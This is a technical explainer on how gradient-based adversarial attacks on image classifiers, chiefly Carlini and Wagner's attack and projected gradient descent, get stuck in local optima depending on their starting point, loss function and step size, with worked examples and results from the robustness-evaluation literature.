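# Local optima in the search for adversarial perturbations: how the C&amp;W attack and projected gradient descent depend on their starting point

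## What a perturbation search has to solve

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that makes a machine-learning classifier give a wrong answer. In the best-known cases, altering a photograph's pixels too slightly for a person to notice changes the label that an image classifier predicts. Researchers search for such perturbations to find out how far they can trust a classifier. Most of their methods, including projected gradient descent (PGD) and Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner's attack (C&W), treat the search as an optimisation problem and follow gradients. Depending on where it starts, such a search can stop at a local optimum, a point that is better than everything near it but still far from the best available.

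A neural-network classifier takes an input x, a list of n numbers such as pixel intensities between 0 and 1, and computes a score Z_i(x), called a logit, for each class i. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities p_i = exp(Z_i) / Σ_j exp(Z_j). Logits of 2, 1 and −1 become probabilities of about 70.5%, 26% and 3.5%. The classifier picks the class with the largest logit. If y is the true class, the margin is Z_y minus the largest other logit, and the classifier errs when the margin is negative. In the example, the margin is 1 if the first class is the true one.

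PGD and C&W are white-box attacks, so the attacker knows the model's architecture and every weight. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) calls this assumption conservative and realistic, since an attacker without such access can train a substitute model, attack that, and transfer the result to the target. Knowing the weights lets the attacker compute gradients with the same backpropagation routine used in training, but with the weights held fixed and the loss differentiated with respect to the input. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel changes. The loss is often cross-entropy, L = −log p_y, which grows as the probability p_y of the true class falls. It is a smooth surrogate for whether the classifier errs, which is a yes-or-no function with zero gradient almost everywhere.

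### Two problems and four ways to measure a change

A fixed-budget attack begins with a limit ε on the size of the change. All changes within the limit form the perturbation ball, and the attack looks for the worst of them:

maximise L(x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

PGD is the standard attack on this problem, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, also placed at the centre of training robust models. A minimum-norm attack has no budget. It looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and C&W is the classic example:

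minimise ‖δ‖ over δ, subject to argmax_i Z_i(x + δ) ≠ y and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

Both problems have a targeted version, in which the attacker wants one particular wrong label t. An attacker who would accept any wrong label can run the targeted search once for each and keep the closest result.

The two problems are closely related, because the ball of radius ε contains an adversarial perturbation exactly when ε is at least r₀, the size of the smallest one. A method that could tell, for every ε, whether the ball contains an adversarial perturbation could therefore find r₀ by bisection. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) did this with an exact solver, which either finds an adversarial perturbation in the ball or proves that there is none. For one input to an aircraft collision-avoidance network, it narrowed r₀ to between 0.025 and 0.05.

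Everything so far leaves open what "size" means. Attackers usually pick one of four measures. The ℓ0 measure counts the changed entries (it is not strictly a norm, though everyone calls it one). The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes, the ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single entry. Two perturbations of a four-pixel image show how much the choice matters:

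| Perturbation δ | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.03, −0.04, 0, 0) | 2 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| (0.03, 0.03, 0.03, 0.03) | 4 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

The second perturbation is smaller under ℓ∞ but larger under the other three norms, so an ℓ∞ budget of 0.035 allows it but not the first. A numerical budget for one norm can't be reused for another, because changing every pixel of a 784-pixel image by 0.1 gives a perturbation with an ℓ∞ norm of 0.1, an ℓ2 norm of 2.8 and an ℓ1 norm of 78.4. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that no such measure captures human perception perfectly.

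### Why the search can stop short

Cross-entropy, written in terms of the logits as log Σ_j exp(Z_j) − Z_y, is convex. But the attacker controls δ rather than the logits, and Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* that the loss is generally not convex in δ unless the model is linear in its input. Even a linear model leaves a difficulty, because a fixed-budget attack maximizes the loss. Gradient descent on a convex function leads to the minimum from any starting point, whereas gradient ascent can lead to different local maxima on the boundary of the budget, depending on where it starts.

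Suppose an attacker can change one input number of the three-class classifier with logits 2, 1 and −1 by δ, where δ is between −1 and 1. The true class's logit stays at 2, class A's is 1 + 0.8δ, and class B's is −1 − 4δ. At δ = 0 the loss is 0.35 and increases with δ, so a search that follows the gradient moves to δ = 1. There the loss is 0.60, but class A's logit is only 1.8, so the classifier is still correct. At δ = −1, class B's logit is 3, the loss is 1.36 and the classifier errs. A search with small steps finds this error only if it starts below about δ = −0.08, so it misses the error when it starts from the unchanged input.

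Both ends of the interval are local optima, points that no small allowed move improves. A stationary point is one where no allowed direction gives an improvement to first order, which is a weaker condition. Both ends are stationary (at δ = 1 the gradient still points right, but that direction leads out of the ball). The point near −0.08, where the gradient is zero and the loss is lowest, is also stationary. The basin of a local optimum is the set of starting points from which a given search ends there, and in this example the two basins meet at −0.08.

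For a linear classifier, the difference Z_j − Z_y is linear in δ, so the attacker can compute its maximum over the ball directly, one rival class at a time. This does not work for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which compute max(0, z). Their logits are linear in the input only within a region where no unit switches between active and inactive. The ball can span many such regions, and the loss can have many separate peaks across them.

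PGD searches for maxima of the loss, while C&W searches for minima of a penalised distance. PGD is called "descent" because Mądry and colleagues describe it as descent on the negative loss, which is the same as ascent on the loss. Negating a function turns its maxima into minima but makes it no easier to search. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) found that C&W sometimes settled in a local minimum on a small digit classifier although a closer adversarial example existed.

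### The first attacks

Concern about local optima dates back to the first gradient attacks. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which dates from 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) attacked detectors of malicious PDF files by gradient descent, projecting back whenever a step went beyond a maximum distance. They warned that the descent may end at a local minimum without evading the detector. To address this, they added a term to the objective that pulled the search towards regions full of legitimate files.

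*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) named adversarial examples and posed the targeted minimum-norm problem in ℓ2. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found the condition on the label awkward to handle, so they moved it into the objective and minimised c‖δ‖ + L(x + δ, t), keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. They used box-constrained L-BFGS, a descent method that estimates the curvature of a function from its recent gradients. A large c keeps the change small and a small c lets the loss dominate, so they repeated the search with different values of c to find a close image with the target label. They note that this method would be exact for convex losses but is only approximate for neural networks. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, root-mean-square changes of about 0.06 per pixel reduced the accuracy of two small networks to zero, whereas random noise with a standard deviation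 of 1 left about half of the digits correctly labelled. For the networks with hidden layers, the distortions that their table calls minimal are only the smallest that the search found.

L-BFGS was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step. Near x the loss is roughly L(x) + δ·∇L, with the gradient taken in the input. Under an ℓ∞ budget each pixel can move independently, so the best choice for this linear approximation is to push every pixel by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss:

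δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The approximation predicts a gain of ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries, so small contributions from hundreds of pixels add up. For logistic regression, a linear model with two classes, the step is exactly optimal. At ε = 0.25, it raised the error rate in telling 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%. A nonlinear network on the full digit set mislabelled 89.4% of the FGSM images at the same budget. We can't tell from FGSM alone whether the remaining images had no adversarial perturbation within the budget or whether the step missed one that existed. On the three-class example above, FGSM with ε = 1 moves to δ = 1 and fails.

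Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) iterated FGSM in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*. Their basic iterative method moves each pixel by a small α in the direction of the gradient's sign, clips the result to within ε of the original image, recomputes the gradient and repeats. With pixels on a scale from 0 to 255, they used α = 1 and set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, a heuristic that lets the image reach the edge of the ball without too much computation. They compared the methods on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. FGSM cut the classifier's accuracy by half even at the smallest values of ε, and the iterated version reduced it further for ε below 48. Every run began at the original image, so a second run would have repeated the first. PGD in Mądry and colleagues' experiments uses essentially the same update but starts from random points in the ball.

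### What a failure leaves open

Kurakin and colleagues note that none of their methods guarantees a misclassified image. When a search does succeed, the result is easy to check by measuring the size of δ and running the classifier on x + δ, regardless of how the attacker found δ. When a search fails, either the ball contains no adversarial perturbation or the search missed one, and the failure alone doesn't show which.

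The same asymmetry affects reported robust accuracy. Yadav and colleagues define it as one minus the probability that some δ in the ball leads to a wrong label. Nobody can try every δ, so researchers use an attack to search for one that causes an error. Every error the attack finds is real, but it may miss others, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value. Suppose a classifier labels 950 of 1,000 test images correctly and an attack breaks 400 of those. The measured robust accuracy is 55%. If the attack missed perturbations for 60 of the remaining 550 images, the true value is 49%. Running another attack on the same images and keeping the best result for each can lower the measured value but not raise it. Similarly, a minimum-norm attack returns a perturbation at least as large as r₀.

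An upper bound can be worthless, as Carlini and Wagner showed with defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened output probabilities of a first. Earlier attacks had succeeded 95% of the time on ordinary networks and 0.5% on distilled ones. Carlini and Wagner's attacks found adversarial examples for every image they tried on the distilled networks, which showed that the earlier attacks had failed because they were weak.

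For ReLU networks, deciding exactly whether an adversarial perturbation exists within an ℓ∞ ball is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed solution to such a problem quickly, but nobody knows a method that always finds one in time polynomial in the size of the problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Katz and colleagues proved NP-completeness for the general question of whether any input to a ReLU network satisfies a given set of linear conditions on the network's inputs and outputs. The attacker's question has this form because an ℓ∞ ball is a set of linear limits on the pixels and "class j outscores class y" is a linear condition on the logits.

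Their proof turns a classic hard problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or not-b or c", and the task is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause holds. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, and each clause becomes a ReLU unit that computes

1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

where the q's are the clause's three terms. For inputs of exactly 0 or 1 this equals 1 if at least one term is true and 0 otherwise. The sum over all clauses reaches the number of clauses only if the formula has a solution, so a fast way to decide what the network can output would be a fast way to solve 3-SAT. Further units force the inputs close to 0 or 1.

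In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) found and repaired gaps in this argument. One gap was in the easy half, the proof that a solution can be checked quickly, which did not bound how many digits the solution might need. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which ReLUs are active, which leaves only a linear program that can be solved in polynomial time. They also showed that the problem stays hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

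Less ambitious goals are also intractable in the worst case. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) proves that the fixed-budget maximisation is NP-hard for ReLU networks. According to *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018), no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a result within a factor of roughly ln n of the smallest ℓ1 distortion in a network of n neurons, unless P = NP. PGD with a fixed number of steps runs in polynomial time, so on the same assumption no deterministic polynomial-time rule for choosing its starting points can make it correct on every network. However, the networks in these proofs encode logic puzzles. Katz and colleagues found that the solver could ignore many of the ReLUs in their trained networks. Experiments are needed to measure how often a gradient search misses an error in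 a trained classifier.

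## Choosing the loss that the attack optimises

The choice of surrogate loss affects where a gradient search gets stuck. In the one-number example above, the logits are 2 for the true class, 1 + 0.8δ for class A and −1 − 4δ for class B. Small-step ascent on cross-entropy finds the error from starting points below about −0.08, which make up 46% of the interval. Suppose the attacker keeps the same classifier and budget but maximises the negated margin, max(Z_A, Z_B) − Z_y. This loss increases with δ wherever A is the stronger rival, so the search finds the error only from starting points below δ = −0.42, where A and B tie. Those points make up 29% of the interval.

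### Cross-entropy on a confident model

Differentiating the first term of cross-entropy, L = log Σ_j exp(Z_j) − Z_y, by Z_i gives the probability p_i, and the second term adds −1 for the true class only. By the chain rule, the gradient in the input is

∇ₓL = −(1 − p_y) ∇ₓZ_y + Σ_{i≠y} p_i ∇ₓZ_i

The rivals' weights add up to 1 − p_y, so the whole gradient fades as the model becomes sure of the true class.

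A model can be very sure without being any more robust. Multiplying all its logits by a positive number α leaves their order alone, so no prediction changes on any input, but the probabilities do change. For logits of 2, 1 and −1, the slopes of the loss in the original logits are:

| α | p_y | Slope in Z_y | Slope in Z_A | Slope in Z_B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.378 | −0.062 | 0.034 | 0.028 |
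| 1 | 0.705 | −0.295 | 0.260 | 0.035 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | −0.00045 | 0.00045 | 9 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros in the last row come from rounding, because exp(−1,000) is smaller than the smallest positive number a computer can store in 64 bits. Under an ℓ∞ budget, PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so any nonzero entry, however small, produces a full-sized step, but an exact zero produces none.

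Croce and Hein demonstrated this in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020), using a published defence for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They ran 100 steps of PGD on cross-entropy against 1,000 test images, dividing the logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. With the original logits, almost every gradient entry was exactly zero and the attack was ineffective. Dividing the logits was enough to give a lower and much more accurate estimate of robust accuracy.

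Defensive distillation creates the same problem. It divides the logits by a constant during training, so the network learns larger logits to compensate, and the softmax saturates once the defender removes the divisor. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) proposes multiplying the logits by a random positive factor to defend against attackers who see only the model's scores. This distorts the gap between the top two classes, which these attackers try to close. A white-box attacker can avoid the defence by reading the logits before the multiplication.

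Rescaling also changes the gradient's direction, because it shifts weight between the rivals. At α = 10 nearly all of the weight is on class A, while at α = 0.1 the two rivals have almost equal weight. Class B's logit changes five times as fast with δ as class A's, so with equal weights it determines the direction. Dividing the logits by 10 in the one-number example therefore removes the wrong basin, and the search finds the error from every start, including the unchanged input. Multiplying them by 10 moves the boundary between the basins to −0.38, close to its position under the margin.

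### Seven objectives on the same digits

C&W minimises ‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ), where f should be zero or less exactly when the classifier outputs the target label t. Carlini and Wagner tried seven candidates for f on 1,000 MNIST instances. For each they ran 20 steps of binary search over the constant c, with 10,000 iterations of Adam (a gradient method that adapts its step size to each variable) at every value of c. They also varied how the attack keeps pixels between 0 and 1, which mattered less for the best objectives. The results below are for the change of variables that their final attack uses, with the mean ℓ2 distance followed by the success rate:

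| Objective | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 2.46 (100%) | 4.35 (100%) | 7.76 (100%) |
| Largest other probability minus p_t, floored at 0 | 4.55 (80%) | 3.22 (44%) | 2.93 (18%) |
| The same gap, smoothed | 4.54 (77%) | 3.47 (44%) | 3.09 (17%) |
| 0.5 − p_t, floored at 0 | 5.01 (86%) | 4.03 (55%) | 3.55 (24%) |
| Based on log p_t | 1.97 (100%) | 3.58 (100%) | 6.42 (100%) |
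| Largest other logit minus Z_t, floored at 0 | 1.94 (100%) | 3.47 (100%) | 6.03 (100%) |
| The same gap, smoothed | 1.96 (100%) | 3.53 (100%) | 6.20 (100%) |

Carlini and Wagner report that the best and worst objectives differ in quality by a factor of three. The easiest-target column shows this best. The small distances in the last column are misleading because the means include only successful attacks. When an objective succeeds on 18% of the hardest targets, its mean distance is calculated over the images that were easiest to attack.

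Carlini and Wagner's explanation is that no single value of c suits the whole search when the loss depends on the target's probability. Moving a short distance s away from the clean image adds s to the distance term and lowers the loss term by about c · s · |∇f|, so the search doesn't leave the image unless c is greater than 1/|∇f|. The target's logit rises almost linearly on the straight line from an image to its adversarial example, so its probability follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at the start. They measured an average gradient of about 2⁻²⁰ around the clean image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. The search therefore needs a c of about a million to get started, but once the gradient has grown, the same c makes the loss term outweigh the distance term by several hundred thousand to one. The search then takes whatever direction reduces f fastest and settles on a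 needlessly distant example. When they tried constants from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰, the average constant for the 0.5 − p_t objective was 10⁶. The slope of the logit gap hardly changes along the path, so one constant can work throughout.

In Carlini and Wagner's table, cross-entropy succeeded every time, with distances 25–29% larger than those of the logit gap. These results don't fit their claims that the argument above extends to cross-entropy and that cross-entropy performs worst. The argument applies to the raw probability p_t, whose slope in Z_t is p_t(1 − p_t). Taking the logarithm removes the factor p_t, so the slope of −log p_t is −(1 − p_t), which is close to −1 at the clean image. With logits of 20, 10 and −10 and the third class as the target, the slopes of cross-entropy in the three logits are about 1, 0.00005 and −1. With the same logits, the untargeted version, which pushes p_y down,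 has slopes of at most 0.00005 in magnitude. Saturation is therefore mainly a problem for untargeted cross-entropy and for losses built on raw probabilities.

### The margin and DLR losses

The untargeted counterpart of the logit gap is the margin loss, which many papers call the CW loss:

margin loss = max_{i≠y} Z_i − Z_y

The margin loss is the largest logit among the wrong classes minus the true class's logit, so it is positive when the classifier errs. Its derivative is −1 with respect to the true logit and +1 with respect to the largest wrong one, however confident the model is. Multiplying the logits by a positive factor α multiplies the loss by α and leaves the gradient's sign unchanged in exact arithmetic, although Croce and Hein warn that an extreme factor could still mask the gradient.

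They proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss to remove the dependence on scale:

DLR = −(Z_y − max_{i≠y} Z_i) / (Z_π1 − Z_π3)

Here Z_π1 and Z_π3 are the largest and third-largest logits. For logits of 2, 1 and −1 the loss is −1/3. Multiplying every logit by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, doesn't change the loss. It lies between −1 and 0 while the classifier is correct. The formula needs at least three classes and is undefined when the top three logits tie, in which case *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) sets the loss to 0. Because of the denominator, lowering the third logit from −1 to −3 raises the loss from −1/3 to −1/5 even though the true class leads by as much as before, so part of the gradient goes toward lowering the logit of a class that may not matter.

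An untargeted attack raises a loss for the true label y, while a targeted attack lowers one for the target label t. For the margin loss, a targeted attack minimises max_{i≠t} Z_i − Z_t. With DLR, the ratio (Z_y − Z_t) / (Z_π1 − Z_π3) would equal 1 and have zero gradient whenever the classifier was correct and the target ranked third. Croce and Hein therefore replace Z_π3 in the denominator with the average of the third- and fourth-largest logits.

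On 43 models trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks, the best fixed-step version of untargeted PGD left an average robust accuracy of 54.84% with cross-entropy, 50.42% with the margin loss and 50.47% with DLR. Replacing the fixed step size with an automatic schedule (APGD) lowered the cross-entropy figure by less than one point, so the choice of loss mattered more here than the step size. On individual models, though, the margin loss did up to 21% worse than DLR and never more than 5% better. On models trained for ℓ2, the losses barely differed.

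Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos (2022) independently compared the losses on 25 models in *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*, running 100 steps of PGD from the clean image. The margin loss gave a lower robust accuracy than cross-entropy on 22 models, the same on one and a higher one on two. It also gave a lower robust accuracy than DLR on all 25, usually by less than a percentage point. All of these models came from a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, whereas Croce and Hein's set included defences that mask their gradients. DLR seems to protect the attack against oddly scaled logits, but to make it slightly weaker on models that don't have them.

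Neither cross-entropy nor the margin loss gave the stronger attack on every model. On one CIFAR-10 model, robust accuracy was 56.00% with cross-entropy and 51.88% with the margin loss, so the margin loss was stronger. On another, cross-entropy was stronger, with 46.28% compared with 47.44% for the margin loss.

### Where the strongest rival changes

The maximum in the margin loss has a kink wherever two classes tie for the largest logit. The gradient jumps there because it switches from one class to the other. For an untargeted attack, which maximises the loss, the kink is the bottom of a valley, and the search moves away from it on either side. In the one-number example, there is a kink at δ = −0.42, and a search that starts just to its right moves towards class A, even though class B would have been the better choice. An attacker can avoid this by running a targeted search for each class.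 The targeted loss for B against the true class is −3 − 4δ, so a search that uses it reaches the error from every start.

A targeted attack minimises the loss, so the slopes on both sides of a kink can lead towards it. A step that lowers the strongest rival class's score may raise the runner-up's, and the next step then reverses the change. *Constrained Gradient Descent* (Lin, Lucas and colleagues, 2022) reports this for a CIFAR-10 image in an attack targeting class 7. During the last 40 of 100 steps, the highest-scoring class alternated between 8 and 9, and class 7 never overtook them. On one defended model, 226 of 512 sampled images had at least one budget at which the prediction switched to the same class ten or more times.

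Their minimal difference (MD) loss pushes down every class that is ahead of the target:

MD = Σ_{i≠t} max(0, Z_i − Z_t + 10⁻¹⁵)

The tiny constant deals with exact ties. If the target's logit is 0 and the others are 2, 1.9 and −1, the margin loss lowers only the first. MD lowers the first two together and leaves the third unchanged because it is already below the target's. This fix applies only to targeted attacks, since an untargeted attack needs just one other class to have a higher logit than the true class. For untargeted attacks, Lin and colleagues used a variant of the margin loss.

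In Lin and colleagues' own tests on seven CIFAR-10 models and two ImageNet models, MD found on average 0.5–12.3% more adversarial examples than the other losses with the same optimiser, Auto-PGD, depending on the dataset and model. These are relative gains, so if an attack using another loss found 5,000 examples, one using MD would find between 5,025 and 5,615. The other losses still found some examples that MD missed. Against one CIFAR-10 model, in an average set of 10,000 attempts, MD found 234 examples that cross-entropy missed and missed 124 that cross-entropy found.

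### High loss without an error

The search can also fail even when it reaches a high loss, because cross-entropy can be high at a point that the classifier still labels correctly. With K classes, a correct prediction requires p_y to be at least 1/K, which allows a loss of up to ln K. A wrong prediction requires p_y to be at most 1/2, so its loss can be as low as ln 2. For ten classes, a loss between 0.69 and 2.30 can therefore occur with either a correct or a wrong prediction. The margin loss has no such overlap, since it changes sign where the prediction changes.

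*SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a ten-class model. One perturbation reduced the true class's probability to 30.25%, but the rest was spread across the other classes, none of which exceeded 20.24%, so the attack failed with a cross-entropy loss of 1.196. Another perturbation of the same image left the true class at 34.74% but raised one other class to 57.45%, so the attack succeeded with a loss of only 1.057. PGD on cross-entropy would select the first perturbation because its loss is higher.

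Even a perfect optimiser can miss an adversarial example if it maximises cross-entropy. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) constructs a linear three-class problem with two inputs in which the point that maximises cross-entropy over the whole ball is still classified correctly, while a point that maximises the margin loss is misclassified. Restarting the search on cross-entropy would only lead back to the same correctly classified point.

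Liu and colleagues estimate that such cases make up 1.5–3% of examples. On one adversarially trained network (a network trained on attacked images), PGD failed on 190 images where C&W succeeded, even though PGD's perturbations gave a cross-entropy 0.105 higher on average. Their own attack, sequential difference maximization (SDM), failed on only 20 of the 190. It first lowers the true class's probability. In later stages it maximises a ratio that favours a larger gap between the highest-scoring wrong class and the true class while holding down the second-ranked class, then the third, and so on. Each stage starts where the previous one ended.

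SDM improves on PGD with cross-entropy, but much of the reported gain comes from the margin loss. On a CIFAR-10 network trained with a defence called MART, PGD succeeded on 48.47% of images, C&W confined to the same ball on 53.70%, and SDM on 54.43%. Liu and colleagues state that SDM was the strongest attack at every budget, but their table shows APGD slightly ahead on CIFAR-10 from 16/255 upwards. SDM's success rate was on average 0.25% lower than that of AutoAttack, the ensemble of four attacks that Croce and Hein built as a minimum test for defences, but SDM needed 15–20% of the computation. These results all come from Liu and colleagues' own experiments, reported in a preprint of May 2026. SDM also works with probabilities, so saturation remains a risk. The slope of its first-stage loss with respect to the true logit is −p_y(1 − p_y), which approaches zero when the model is very confident.

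### Alternating losses

A local optimum of cross-entropy may still have a useful gradient under the margin loss, so changing the loss partway through a run can free a stalled search. Antoniou and colleagues split 100 steps of PGD into two or three equal stages with a different loss in each. Starting with cross-entropy and switching to the margin loss gave a lower robust accuracy than either loss alone on all 25 models. Compared with the better of the two losses, switching lowered robust accuracy by an average of 1.05 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 0.81 on CIFAR-100 (a similar set with 100 classes) and 2.08 on ImageNet. Combining the margin loss with DLR gained almost nothing, presumably because the two are so similar, and using all three losses was only marginally better than the best pair. Switching helps only if the losses lead the search in different directions. In the one-number example,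 δ = 1 is a local maximum of cross-entropy, the margin loss and DLR, so switching between them does not free a search that has reached it.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Imbalanced Gradients*, instead alternate between the two terms of the margin loss, because one term can dominate the gradient and lead the search the wrong way. In their illustration, an input at 0 may move by up to 2 in either direction. Lowering the true class's score pulls the search to +2, where the prediction is still correct, but raising the rival's score would have led to an error at −2. On four defended CIFAR-10 models, PGD succeeded more often when it maximised the rival's logit alone than when it used the whole margin loss. Their margin decomposition (MD) attack, which is unrelated to the MD loss, starts each run on one term and finishes it on the full loss, switching the starting term at each restart. For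 6 of the 17 defences they tested, robustness under this attack was more than 2% lower than under the best previous single attack. They name label smoothing, which trains a model on softened labels, as a major cause of the imbalance.

Independent tests by Antoniou and colleagues provide some support for this attack. On all 15 of their CIFAR-10 models, it gave a lower robust accuracy than PGD with any single loss, although its decreasing step size may account for part of the difference. Their own attack, which alternates between three losses, used the same step sizes and gave an even lower robust accuracy on 13 of the models, by less than half a percentage point each time. The evidence for an advantage from alternating whole losses comes only from their own tests.

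## Running projected gradient descent

Once the attacker has chosen a loss, a PGD run needs a starting point, a step size α and a number of steps T. Let x be the original image, z_k the candidate after k steps and f(z) the surrogate loss at z. The run then goes as follows:

1. Start at z₀ = x or at a random point in the perturbation ball, clip every pixel to between 0 and 1, and save z₀ as the best point so far.
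2. Compute the gradient g = ∇f(z_k) by backpropagation.
3. Take a step of size α uphill, to z_k + α · sign(g) for an ℓ∞ budget or z_k + α · g/‖g‖₂ for an ℓ2 budget.
4. Project the result back onto the ball of radius ε around x.
5. Clip every pixel to between 0 and 1. This gives z_{k+1}.
6. If f(z_{k+1}) is higher than the best value so far, save z_{k+1} as the best point.
7. Go back to line 2 until the run has taken T steps, then return the best point.

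This is FGSM when T = 1, α = ε and the search starts from the original image. Line 6 matters because a step can lower the loss, so the last point may not be the best. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy should also save any misclassified candidate, since a later one can have a higher loss but be classified correctly.

### The step and the projection

A small step d changes the loss by about g·d, where g is the gradient of the loss. If no pixel may move by more than α, the sign step gives the largest predicted gain, α‖g‖₁, for the same reason as in FGSM. If instead the Euclidean length of d may not exceed α, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives g·d ≤ α‖g‖₂, with equality when d is the normalised step αg/‖g‖₂.

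For a gradient of (0.3, −0.4) and α = 0.01, the sign step is (0.01, −0.01) and the normalised step is (0.006, −0.008). The sign step ignores the size of each entry, so a pixel that hardly affects the loss changes as much as the one that affects it most. Chiang, Geiping and colleagues (2019) note in *WITCHcraft* that researchers have been puzzled by why signed gradients work better than raw ones. They suggest that the strong fluctuations signed gradients cause may help the search leave poor solutions where the gradient is small.

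Projection replaces a point outside the allowed set with the nearest point inside it. For ℓ∞ the allowed set is a box, so the attacker clips each pixel separately to between max(0, x_i − ε) and min(1, x_i + ε), which covers lines 4 and 5 at once. For ℓ2 the attacker shrinks the whole perturbation when it is too long:

δ ← δ · min(1, ε/‖δ‖₂)

Clipping the pixels after shrinking δ never lengthens δ, so the result is always allowed, but it may not be the nearest allowed point. Take a two-pixel image (1, 0.5) with ε = 0.5, and suppose a step leads to δ = (0.6, 0.8). Shrinking gives (0.3, 0.4). The first pixel is already at its maximum, so clipping leaves (0, 0.4), whereas the nearest allowed perturbation is (0, 0.5). The perturbation is likely to fall furthest short of ε on images with many pixels at 0 or 1, such as MNIST digits.

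### What the theory guarantees

There is a convergence theorem for a close relative of this algorithm. Suppose the gradient of f is β-Lipschitz, which means that between any two points it changes by at most β times their Euclidean distance. Suppose also that the attacker takes plain gradient steps of size 1/β with an exact projection P:

z_{k+1} = P(z_k + ∇f(z_k)/β)

The gradient mapping G_k = β(z_{k+1} − z_k) measures how much of the gradient the search can still use. It equals the gradient when the projection changes nothing, and it is zero exactly at stationary points. (The first-order stationarity score, a check on finished searches, is zero at the same points.) If f* is the highest loss in the allowed set, then over K steps

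min_k ‖G_k‖² ≤ 2β(f* − f(z₀))/K

To prove this, write d for the move z_{k+1} − z_k. The allowed set is convex and P picks its nearest point, so the line from the projected point to any other allowed point makes an angle of at least 90° with the line to the unprojected point. Applied to z_k, this gives ∇f(z_k)·d ≥ β‖d‖². The Lipschitz condition limits how far the loss can fall short of its linear approximation:

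f(z_{k+1}) ≥ f(z_k) + ∇f(z_k)·d − (β/2)‖d‖²

Together, the two inequalities show that the step raises the loss by at least (β/2)‖d‖², which is ‖G_k‖²/(2β). The total gain over K steps is at most f* − f(z₀), so the sum of the ‖G_k‖² is at most 2β(f* − f(z₀)). The smallest of K numbers is no larger than their average, which gives the bound.

So the loss never falls, and the search gets as close to stationary as the attacker likes, although making the gradient mapping ten times smaller can take a hundred times as many steps. The bound doesn't involve the loss at the point the search approaches. In the one-number example from the first section, β = 5.76 is large enough for cross-entropy, because the second derivative is the variance of the three logits' slopes (0, 0.8 and −4) and can't exceed (4.8/2)². Starting from the unchanged input, the search reaches δ = 1 in just under 30 steps and stays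 there with a gradient mapping of exactly zero, although the loss at δ = −1 is more than twice as high.

Real attacks don't meet the conditions of the theorem, for three reasons. The first is that ReLU networks have kinks, where the gradient jumps, so no finite β works. For example, the loss −|δ − 0.3| has a slope of 1 below its peak and −1 above it, so a search with fixed steps can jump back and forth over the peak forever without its gradient shrinking.

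Even when the loss is smooth, a sign step may lower it if the gradient is small. Away from the boundary, a sign step on an image with n pixel values is guaranteed to raise the loss by only α‖g‖₁ − βnα²/2, which is positive only when the average absolute gradient entry exceeds βα/2. The third departure from the theorem is the step size. Nobody knows β for a trained network, so attackers set α from the budget ε. The theorem's steps also shrink with the gradient, whereas sign steps and normalised steps stay the same length even near a peak.

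### Choosing a step size

A search needs enough total movement to cross the ball. In T steps a pixel can change by at most Tα, and opposite faces of an ℓ∞ ball are 2ε apart. A common rule sets α = 2.5ε/T, which is enough to cross the ball and leaves 0.5ε for changes of direction. For ε = 8/255, this gives steps of 2/255 in a ten-step attack, the setting Liu and colleagues used when they trained their defended networks. For 100 steps it gives 0.2/255.

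Steps that are too large make the search oscillate. Suppose the loss along one pixel peaks at δ = 0.33 and the search starts from 0 with sign steps of 0.2. It ends up alternating between 0.2 and 0.4, and never gets closer to the peak than 0.07. With steps of 0.1, it would alternate between 0.3 and 0.4 and come within 0.03. A pixel whose gradient keeps the same sign doesn't have this problem, because the projection holds it at the edge of the ball.

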